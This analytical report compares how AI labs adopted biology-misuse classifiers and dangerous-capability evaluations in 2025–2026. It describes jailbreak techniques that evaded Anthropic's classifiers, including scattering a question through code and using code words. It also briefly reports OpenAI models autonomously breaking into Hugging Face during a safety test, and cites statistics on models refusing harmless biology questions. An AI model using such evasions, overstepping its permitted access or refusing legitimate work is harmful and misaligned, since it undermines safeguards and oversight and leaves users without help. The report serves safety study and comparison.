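*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that Anthropic's researchers designed against universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on nearly every question in a field, such as chemical weapons. Somebody trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions in a row, so a trick that works only once is much less useful to them.

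The developer starts by writing a constitution, a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not help with. The rules might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes large numbers of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize disguised requests. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

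The researchers use the examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request, and the output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reported that Claude Opus was explaining how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets when the chat shut down mid-sentence. The commenter guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had set off the biology filter.

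Stopping midway makes the output classifier harder to train. The training examples carry one label for the whole answer, but the classifier has to judge an answer from its beginning. It also can't take back a decision to stop, so what matters in use is the highest estimate so far, not the latest one. Training directly on the highest estimate was unstable, so the researchers phased it in:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × (highest s up to t)

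Here s(t) is the estimate after token t, and p(t) is the score that training compares with the label. The weight ω rises from 0 at the start of training to 1 when training is three-quarters complete.

### What the first version cost

The best-known figures for this defense (more than 3,000 hours of human testing, a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals, and 23.7% more computing) describe two different systems.

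The human testers attacked an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. No report showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

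The researchers then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. It stopped over 95% of them, while the model's safety training alone stopped 14%. This version needed 23.7% more computing. Its 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled. Nobody had spent 3,000 hours attacking this lower-overhead version.

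### What changed in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the earlier design. An attacker could get a forbidden question past the input classifier by scattering it through computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also get the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to an output classifier that hadn't seen the question.

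Anthropic's researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, they added a lighter first check that screens every exchange and passes on only suspicious ones. This check never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms don't bother users. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reuses signals the main model already produces. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

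The table counts a flaw as serious if it allowed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
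| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final version would add about 1% to Claude Opus 4's compute, far less than the earlier 23.7%. The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate of early 2025. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The lower rate of serious flaws is based on a single flaw found in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, testers would have expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

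A refusal rate averaged over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology questions that a model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96% of the dangerous questions, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76% of the harmless ones. Most of its mistaken refusals were on topics close to the dangerous ones. A startup that sells a laboratory assistant to virologists could therefore lose far more customers to such refusals than the average suggests.

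### Who announced biological safeguards, and when

On May 22, 2025, about four months after the paper, Anthropic announced the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and vetted customers could get exemptions (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but it couldn't rule that out.

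Three other large labs made similar announcements that summer. OpenAI made one in July for ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on the web. In August, Google DeepMind made one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI made one for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

The developers disclosed very different amounts. Stein-Perlman says Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, OpenAI outlined their safeguards reasonably well and gave decent evidence that they work. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI reported that safety training prevented bad answers to 88% and 97% of inputs in two test sets, and that its monitor scored 84% on a third. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI wrote that it had "deployed filters" but did not explain what they were or how well they worked.

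OpenAI may have had a filter before Anthropic did. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a monitor on o3 and o4-mini that looked for requests about biological and chemical threats. The system card for those models was public by April 21, 2025, when Willison (2025) discussed it in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* concluded that neither model reached the company's "High" danger threshold, so OpenAI seems to have installed the monitor before its own policy required one.

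The gaps between the date of Anthropic's paper and these dates may not be adoption lags. The companies could have arrived at similar safeguards independently, because their models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time. OpenAI explains in *ChatGPT agent* that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that the new one was slightly more capable. Anthropic gave much the same reason for protecting Claude Opus 4. Ideas may also have passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI was already using a first check that takes little compute and a second that takes more, the arrangement that Anthropic's researchers adopted in their 2026 system.

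A fairer measure of delay starts when a developer releases a model that needs the safeguard. By this measure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no delay, and xAI took about a month to announce its filters. This measure also has a weakness, because each company decides which of its models are dangerous. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies never showed that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro lacked dangerous biological abilities. When Marshall and colleagues tested these models in 2026, o3-pro refused 76% of the dangerous questions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about 10%.

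### The comparison through 2026

Their tests, from April to July 2026, also covered developers for which the date of any biological filter is unknown. Where the table gives two percentages, they come from May and July tests of the same model, unless otherwise noted.

| Developer | First known biological filter | Detail disclosed in 2025 | Dangerous questions refused in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 (o3 and o4-mini), expanded in July (ChatGPT agent) | Outline and test results | 67%, then 52% (GPT-5.5) |
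| Anthropic | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Outline and test results | 95% both times (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Google DeepMind | August 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | Almost none | 46%, then 74% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | August 2025 (Grok 4) | Mentioned "filters" | 80%, then 68% (Grok 4.20) |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Under 30% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | 9–10% (three models) |
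| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | 6% (V3.1), under 30% (V4 Pro) |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown | 30–33% (Qwen3.7 Max) |
| Z.ai | Unknown | Unknown | 33% (GLM 5.2) |

A developer listed as "Unknown" may still have a filter. A refusal doesn't prove that it has one, because safety training alone can produce refusals. Llama 3.3 is an old model, so it is a poor guide to what Meta does now.

The four developers with known dates are all large labs, but this is weaker evidence that size speeds adoption than it looks. A company has little reason to build this safeguard until its model is good at biology, and the biggest labs generally build such models first. The order of adoption among the four also doesn't follow size. Google, by far the largest, deployed the safeguard after OpenAI and Anthropic and disclosed less than either.

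Size doesn't explain the other refusal rates well either. Alibaba is much bigger than Z.ai, but their models refused about equally often. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about as rarely as Mistral's models.

The open-weight models all scored below 50%, so openness looks like a better explanation. OpenAI makes both open and closed models, which allows a comparison within one company. Its largest open model, gpt-oss 120B, refused 47% of the dangerous questions, while its closed model GPT-5 refused 73%. But the closed GPT-5 mini also refused only 47%, so OpenAI may protect its less capable models less. Anthropic seems to do the same, since its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41%.

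### When a filter pays for itself

A defense pays for itself when

N(b − c) > F

N is the number of queries a company handles in a year. The benefit b is the defense's value to the company per query, for example from fewer lawsuits and more contracts with cautious customers. The running cost c includes computing and the business lost to mistaken refusals. F is the fixed cost of building and testing the defense, which does not depend on N.

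F was probably large for Anthropic's classifiers. The company paid testers $95,000 in the first program alone, and the 2025 paper has more than 40 authors, which is more people than many startups employ.

Suppose a query costs one cent to answer and a mistaken refusal costs the company ten cents in lost business. For every 1,000 queries, the 2025 version then costs $2.37 in computing and $0.38 in refusals, or $2.75 in total. The 2026 version costs $0.10 and $0.05, or $0.15. The table's benefits and fixed costs are invented for illustration, as are all the figures for the last two options.

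| Option | Benefit per 1,000 queries | Running cost per 1,000 queries | Fixed cost | Queries a year to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the 2025 version | $3.00 | $2.75 | $2 million | 8 billion |
| Build the 2026 version | $3.00 | $0.15 | $2 million | About 700 million |
| Install a free guard model | $2.00 | $0.50 | $20,000 | About 13 million |
| Use a supplier's built-in filter | $3.00 | $0.15 | $2,000 | About 700,000 |

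A large lab with 10 billion queries a year would gain $500,000 from building the 2025 version and $26.5 million from building the 2026 version. A startup with 20 million queries would lose almost $2 million on either one. Anthropic's large cut in running costs makes little difference to the startup because its loss comes from the fixed cost.

Size helps here only if the filter's benefit per query exceeds its running cost. A company that valued the 2025 version at $2.00 per 1,000 queries would lose $0.75 on each 1,000, a net loss of $7.5 million a year for the large lab and only $15,000 for the startup. A company could easily value a filter against biological weapons at less than its running cost, because most of the people the filter protects are not customers. For a large lab in this position, a cheaper filter can turn the annual loss into a gain.

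### Borrowing someone else's filter

A startup can avoid most of the fixed cost by using a guard model, a ready-made classifier that anyone can download. Meta released one called Llama Guard in December 2023. OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies rules that its user writes. A startup that wants to train its own classifier can start with free data such as Nvidia's Aegis 2.0, which contains 34,248 exchanges between people and AI models, sorted into 12 kinds of hazard.

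Given the numbers in the table, a free guard model would leave the startup $10,000 better off. The large lab would do better to build its own, because a small improvement in protection is worth a lot across 10 billion queries.

Guard models have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. An attacker can download the same guard and test attacks on it in private. A general-purpose guard may also miss harmful requests that involve specialized biology. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers resisted attacks better, so a startup that picks the smallest guard to save money gives up some protection.

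A startup that builds on another company's model may need even less, because it gets the supplier's filters automatically. Anthropic runs its classifiers wherever it offers Claude Opus 4, including on other companies' platforms. The startup in the example would gain about $55,000 a year this way. It would still have to deal with risks specific to its own product, such as a contract assistant showing one client's files to another, which a filter for biological weapons won't stop.

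The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) notes that an organization's resources influence which safeguards it chooses, and that classifiers may also suit companies that build on other developers' models. Small companies can therefore have good filters, but they depend on large labs to supply them. If Anthropic decides that a threat doesn't justify building a classifier, a five-person firm that uses Claude won't have one unless it finds one elsewhere.

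### A defense built in by training

A developer can also train the model itself to resist certain attacks, such as prompt injection. For example, a contract assistant that gives all text equal authority may obey an instruction to recommend signing that someone has hidden in the contract.

In April 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published a defense called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The company that runs the product comes first, then the user, then material such as web pages and search results. The researchers trained a model on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions from different levels. It learned to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and ignore those that weren't.

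OpenAI first used the instruction hierarchy in a product in July 2024, with GPT-4o mini, three months after publishing the paper. Like Anthropic's use of its classifiers, this shows how fast a lab can use its own invention, not how fast it adopts outside research. Ampcome's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o4 mini system card* lists the hierarchy among the safeguards of OpenAI's models from 2025.

Use by other developers is much harder to date. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025, the Claude 4 models respected the hierarchy about as well as OpenAI's own. Anthropic must have trained them to do something similar, but it may have developed the method independently. Training models this way involves no visible change to a filter or setting, so outsiders can't tell when a company started doing it unless the company announces it.

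Unlike filtering, training is a one-time cost for the developer and adds almost nothing to the cost of each query, so c in the formula is close to zero. OpenAI also trained its open gpt-oss models on the hierarchy, so a small firm can run a model with this defense on its own server.

Safety training alone often gives weak protection. On a sample of attacks from Anthropic's first testing program, ordinary safety training lowered the success rate from about 16% to 14%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison didn't include the instruction hierarchy, which deals mainly with conflicting instructions rather than users who openly ask for something harmful.

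### Whether the filter is on, and whether it works

Stein-Perlman, who considered stolen model weights a bigger problem than misuse through an API, also noted in 2025 that some companies' safeguards looked adequate if switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on. OpenAI had described its classifiers as "always-on" in a statement quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, but outsiders had no way to check this.

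A year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have blocked.

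Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. The gap didn't affect ordinary customers. Still, dating adoption to May 2025 would count Anthropic as fully protected for 11 months when it wasn't. A company with more platforms has more places where such gaps can occur, so large labs may be especially prone to them.

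Google's adoption date is also uncertain and could be August 2025 or the early summer of 2026, depending on which model one counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused some dangerous biology questions in May 2026, but every refusal came from the model itself. By July 2, almost all of its refusals were blocks by the surrounding service. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) interprets this change as a new or stricter filter.

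Protection can also weaken after release. SecureBio, the organization behind BioTIER, found that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of dangerous questions in early October 2026 and about 80% a month later. Claude Opus 5.5 improved, answering 37% of the harmless questions on October 29 and 57% a week later while still refusing nearly all the dangerous ones.

These tests use plainly worded questions, so they can't show how well a filter holds up against someone trying to get past it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. An attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6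 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

All four models come from large labs, so a shortage of money or engineers probably doesn't explain the difference. Protecting the weaker two didn't require a new discovery either, since, according to FAR.AI, other developers already use defenses against every kind of attack that succeeded. But FAR.AI tested no startups, so its results can't show whether small companies would do worse.

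Companies themselves still have no common standard for reporting such results. Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, write that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them. Independent trackers partly fill the gap. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in chemical and biological weapons tests covering 54 models. In the chemical weapons tests, attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, two models released a day apart in November 2026.

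## Safety evaluations: who runs them and how soon

Before deciding whether a model needs a biology filter, a developer has to know how much the unfiltered model could help someone do harm. It can find out with a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Researchers have published many of these tests, so outsiders can check which companies used them and how soon. However, a company can run a test promptly and still learn little from it.

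### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluation needs a set of tasks, a way to get the model's best performance on them, a human score for comparison, and a rule for what the developer does if the model scores high.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, mostly about experiments that have gone wrong, according to its maker, SecureBio. In the recommended format, each question comes with four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one:

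accuracy = questions with exactly the right set of statements ÷ all questions

Five statements can be combined in 32 ways, so a blind guess would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one answer out of five. Scores from different formats are therefore not comparable. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that o1 scored 59% on 350 SecureBio virology questions with a single answer each. OpenAI's later model o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, but that test was harder to pass by guessing.

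Getting the model's best work is called elicitation. Testers may use a version of the model without refusal training, give it software tools, let it reason for longer or allow several attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A developer that allows one attempt per task and leaves the model's refusals on can truthfully report a low score for a dangerous model. A model that solves a hacking task 10% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts, the number OpenAI used in scoring GPT-5.5 on some hacking challenges. The startup Reflection AI saw a similar effect with Beam, its first open-weight model. In a test of DNA design, Beam succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts but solved all ten tasks at least once in three tries (*Beam Model Technical Report*,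 2026).

Virologists with PhDs, whose scores provide a baseline for the model's, averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties, according to Chow in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The comparison is rough because each expert answered only some of the questions.

Finally, the developer needs a threshold for action. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the level it considers dangerous, which gives it time to prepare. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the danger level, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 assigns no risk level, so outsiders can't tell what score would have made the company act.

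### Why some tests cost so much more than others

A written test is cheap to run. Reflection AI gave Beam the 107 text-only questions from the VCT's second version three times, which produced 321 answers of at most 65,536 tokens each, or up to about 21 million tokens in total. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the test would cost up to about $210, and an engineer could repeat it for the next model with little work.

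Evaluations that need experts cost more. OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare o1's answers with those of human experts, and had six question the model over a week. Another 19 scientists set the human score for a single 108-question test. An outside firm used 34 scenarios to examine whether o1 could help design new weapons.

A human uplift trial, which measures how much further people get with a model than without one, is usually the most expensive test. Panoplia Laboratories ran one with novices in a real laboratory, comparing those with access to AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with those who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and helped pay for it, so its members could share a cost that a startup would have to bear alone.

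Reflection AI ran a cheaper trial without a laboratory. Twenty people with no science education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Even so, the company needed a recruiting company, a consultancy to design the scoring, two outside influenza specialists and an expert to mark the plans.

Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but ten people per group are too few to establish that. Even if one in ten novices could do well with Beam, a group of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped beyond an internet search.

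### Three published tests, developer by developer

The VCT became public on April 22, 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). Cybench, from August 2024, has 40 hacking challenges in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. MASK, from March 2025, tests honesty with 1,000 questions. Testers give the model an incentive to lie, ask separately what it believes, and check whether the two answers conflict.

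The table draws on the companies' own documents and the Future of Life Institute's review of nine developers' flagship models, which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. "Within" gives a maximum lag, because the developer may have reported an earlier result. "None after" marks a censored case, in which the institute's summary of the developer's flagship model includes no result, although an older model's card might contain one.

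| Developer | VCT | Cybench | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before publication | Within 22 months (Claude Opus 4.7) | None after 14 months |
| OpenAI | Similar questions 4.5 months before publication (o1) | None after 21 months | None after 14 months |
| Google DeepMind | Within 14 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | None after 21 months | None after 14 months |
| Meta | None after 13 months | Within 22 months (Muse Spark) | None after 14 months |
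| xAI | 4 months (Grok 4) | 12 months (Grok 4) | 5 months (Grok 4) |
| Reflection AI | 3–4 months after version 2 (Beam) | None in its first report | None in its first report |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None after 13 months | None after 21 months | None after 14 months |

xAI is the only developer with all three, and it reported them in a single document, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). A study that measured adoption by counting named tests would rank it above Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This would be misleading, because those companies often write their own tests. Google DeepMind built a set of hacking challenges with an outside partner and later added harder ones that simulate whole attacks. OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated computer networks and on widely used software with strong defenses.

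The MASK column is the most surprising because xAI, which has no visible safety team, used this published honesty test and the companies with well-known safety teams apparently did not. A personal connection may explain this better than size does. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, co-wrote both MASK and the VCT.

The large labs also had a head start on the VCT. Chow reports that the major labs received the results months before publication, and xAI mentioned the paper in a draft risk policy in February 2025. xAI therefore had at least six months, not four, between learning of the test and reporting a score. A startup that did not receive the results early would have learned of them in April.

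A developer may report a score without acting on it. When the VCT came out, OpenAI told Chow that it had just released o3 and o4-mini with new safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic had included VCT results in its system cards but had not proposed specific safeguards in response, although it deployed its biology classifiers a month later. Google declined to comment. The companies' models were getting better at biology anyway, so it is hard to know how much the VCT influenced any of these decisions.

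Z.ai did publish GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a hacking test that measures whether a model can find weaknesses in real software, but the Future of Life Institute noted that the result was not related to risk assessment. Developers have a commercial reason to publish a good hacking score that they don't have for a virology test, because it can help sell a coding model.

The four developers with no results include Alibaba, one of the largest companies in the table, so size alone didn't lead to adoption. According to the institute, China had no binding national rules on testing for these risks. That may help explain why Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no results, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has none.

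Reflection AI, a startup, ran the text-only VCT on other companies' open models. It thus published virology results for Z.ai and DeepSeek, which had apparently published none for their own flagship models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, the highest of the 13 models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied with Beam at 52%. The experts scored 21.1%, so both developers' models were capable enough to make the tests worthwhile.

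Developers that wait too long to adopt a test may also find it no longer useful. Grok 4 solved 43% of the Cybench challenges in August 2025. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a 35-challenge selection on the first try, and Anthropic said the newest models had nearly reached the top scores on tests of this kind. A developer that first ran Cybench then would have learned very little from a high score.

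### What the nine companies tested, and with whom

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets are more comprehensive than three named tests can be, covering five areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (pursuing hidden goals by deceiving people), and manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

| Developer and model | Areas with published tests | Elicitation methods | Uplift trial | Outside testing before release |
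|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | All five | Extra computing, tools, version without refusals | Not for this model, but for Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | All but manipulation | Extra computing, tools, version with fewer refusals | None mentioned since GPT-5 | US and UK government testers, SecureBio, Apollo Research, Irregular |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | All five | Extra computing, tools, long conversations | Not for this model, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
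| Meta, Muse Spark | All but manipulation | Extra computing, tools, version without refusals | None mentioned | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | All but AI research | Safeguards removed | None mentioned | None specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | None mentioned | None mentioned | None commissioned |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral flagships | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

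The table only partly fits the idea that money matters more for expensive tests. All the uplift trials in it involved large labs, but none of the nine developers reported one for its current flagship model, even though some could easily have paid for it. These trials take months, and the labs now release models so often that a trial may finish after its model is out of date.

None of the nine companies reported having independent experts check its own evaluations, either. These experts would check whether the company ran its tests properly and interpreted the results fairly, rather than run tests of their own.

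xAI has since broadened its testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives harmful manipulation a section of its own, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on AI research, the area missing from the institute's table. The card for Grok 4.5 also includes CyberGym, and xAI added more biology and hacking tests in a later one.

The institute also asked companies about their safety teams, including how many technical staff worked on them. Only Z.ai gave a number, saying that more than ten people in its Safety Center worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI named two leaders and listed subjects ranging from dangerous capabilities to interpretability. Anthropic and Meta each named several teams. Google DeepMind has no published answer to this question, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey.

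These answers are too limited to test whether the size of the safety team predicts adoption, but they suggest that a developer doesn't need a large safety team to run public question sets. Z.ai has a safety team but published no details of dangerous-capability tests, while xAI, with no visible team, published results in four areas. Staff may matter more for work that question sets don't cover, such as designing new tests and deciding how to respond to a worrying score.

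### Do the results support the conclusions?

Stein-Perlman drew on the companies' own evaluation reports to argue that they had not shown their models to be harmless in biology. Models were outscoring almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' specialties. A high score is poor evidence that a model is safe, though it doesn't prove the model is dangerous, since answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory.

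A company could describe OpenAI's o1 as better or worse than experts by choosing which test results to emphasize. In tests before OpenAI added safeguards, experts judged the model's answers more accurate than human experts' answers 75% of the time. On difficult questions about hands-on knowledge, the model beat the median expert, who scored 57%, but not the experts' combined answer, which scored 80%. On a test about mistakes in laboratory procedures, it scored below the median expert's 42%.

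Critics had already raised a similar problem with o1-preview, an earlier version. OpenAI released it before finishing a hands-on laboratory test and relied instead on written tests, including one on which the model did at least as well as experts. In the discussion of *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, BioLP-Bench's author worried that supposedly similar biology tests disagree. Two models could score about the same on one test, while one scored twice as high as the other on another test. Another participant replied that human experts also did half as well on BioLP-Bench, so its questions might be harder. Harder questions would explain lower scores for everyone, but not why the two models' scores diverged.

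A company may also test a different model from the one it releases. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's data did not describe the released o1 and that the company had failed to draw out the model's full ability. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final safety tests. Evaluation results strictly apply only to the version tested, though small changes may well be harmless.

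Reflection AI reports that its model Beam scored 61% on a test about dangerous human pathogens, the best result among 13 open models, compared with an expert reference score of 31%. The company still rated the biological risk as "Limited", the lower rating in its framework, because anyone could already download comparable models. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk one more release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, open models as a whole can become more dangerous in small steps without any single release counting as a serious risk.

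Quick adoption of a test is weak evidence of careful practice. Reflection AI ran a new version of the VCT within about four months, faster than xAI ran the original, but in its decision it seems to have considered the result mainly in comparison with other open models. Anthropic took longer than Reflection AI to report some published tests but reached a more cautious conclusion about Claude Opus 4.7. It wrote that it could hardly be confident either way about whether the model could help make known weapons, so it kept strong protections in place.

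### A model released six weeks before its card

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*. The model still had no system card on July 17, when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, drew attention to the omission. The card's date is August 20, which makes the delay 42 days. That date marks the last update, so an earlier version may have appeared somewhat sooner, but Stein-Perlman also dates xAI's announcement of the model's dangerous abilities to August. The delay was therefore at least three weeks.

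With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 60% on the text-only VCT through its API and 71% in the consumer app, roughly three times the experts' average. xAI called biology the area of highest concern. Customers had been using the model for several weeks without this information. Microsoft, unlike most customers, could run its own safety tests, and it found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly through its cloud service.

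The delay also makes it unclear when xAI adopted the VCT. The company's lag was at most 11 weeks if it ran the test before releasing Grok 4, but a later test could not have influenced the decision to release the model. The card describes the versions available to customers in August, so at least some of the testing may have come after the launch.

xAI had far more money and computing power than any startup, so a lack of resources is an unlikely reason for the delay. A company with a small safety staff and a launch date to meet could easily leave its documentation until last, whatever its total size. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk no later than the release of a new model. Late cards should therefore become rarer among large companies, while smaller ones remain free to publish when they like.

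### Outside testers are short of time and access

Outside testers can catch mistakes that a company overlooks or would prefer not to publish, but only if the company gives them access early enough. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several groups often had to share one connection to the model with a usage cap, so they ran out of requests before finishing a thorough test.

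OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester lasted between two and three weeks. Both raised their usual limits on use but did not remove them. Other testers may have had only days.

Costs are rising too. One testing company told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking test would require buying information about unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and was already doing longer-term work with OpenAI. If groups like METR turn away OpenAI, a small developer may have trouble getting their attention, although it can still hire a commercial tester. Reflection AI, for example, used hacking challenges from the security company Irregular and had the testing company Gray Swan attack Beam before release.

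The companies have considerable control over what outsiders find and publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. OpenAI has the final say over which outside findings go into its system cards. Testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, though they can publish independently about a model once it is public. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers depend on companies giving them access voluntarily and so "have to stay on their good side".

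Even a good test before public release may come too late, because a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Axios reported that OpenAI models autonomously broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a safety test. OpenAI said that outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 after many OpenAI teams were already using it, while Meta said that outside testers finished testing Muse Spark before it reached that stage. Some testers therefore want access while a model is still in training.

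### Inspect and Petri

Free software could help small developers catch up on the parts of testing that are mostly engineering. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), connects a model to tools, runs it through a set of tasks and records the scores. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for bad behavior in longer conversations. One AI model plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge model reads the conversation and grades the tested model's behavior.

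Both large and small developers use Inspect. xAI used it to run Cybench on Grok 4 in 2025, more than a year after Inspect's release. Reflection AI used Inspect for biology tests on Beam and used a version of Petri built on Inspect to look for attempts to escape human control.

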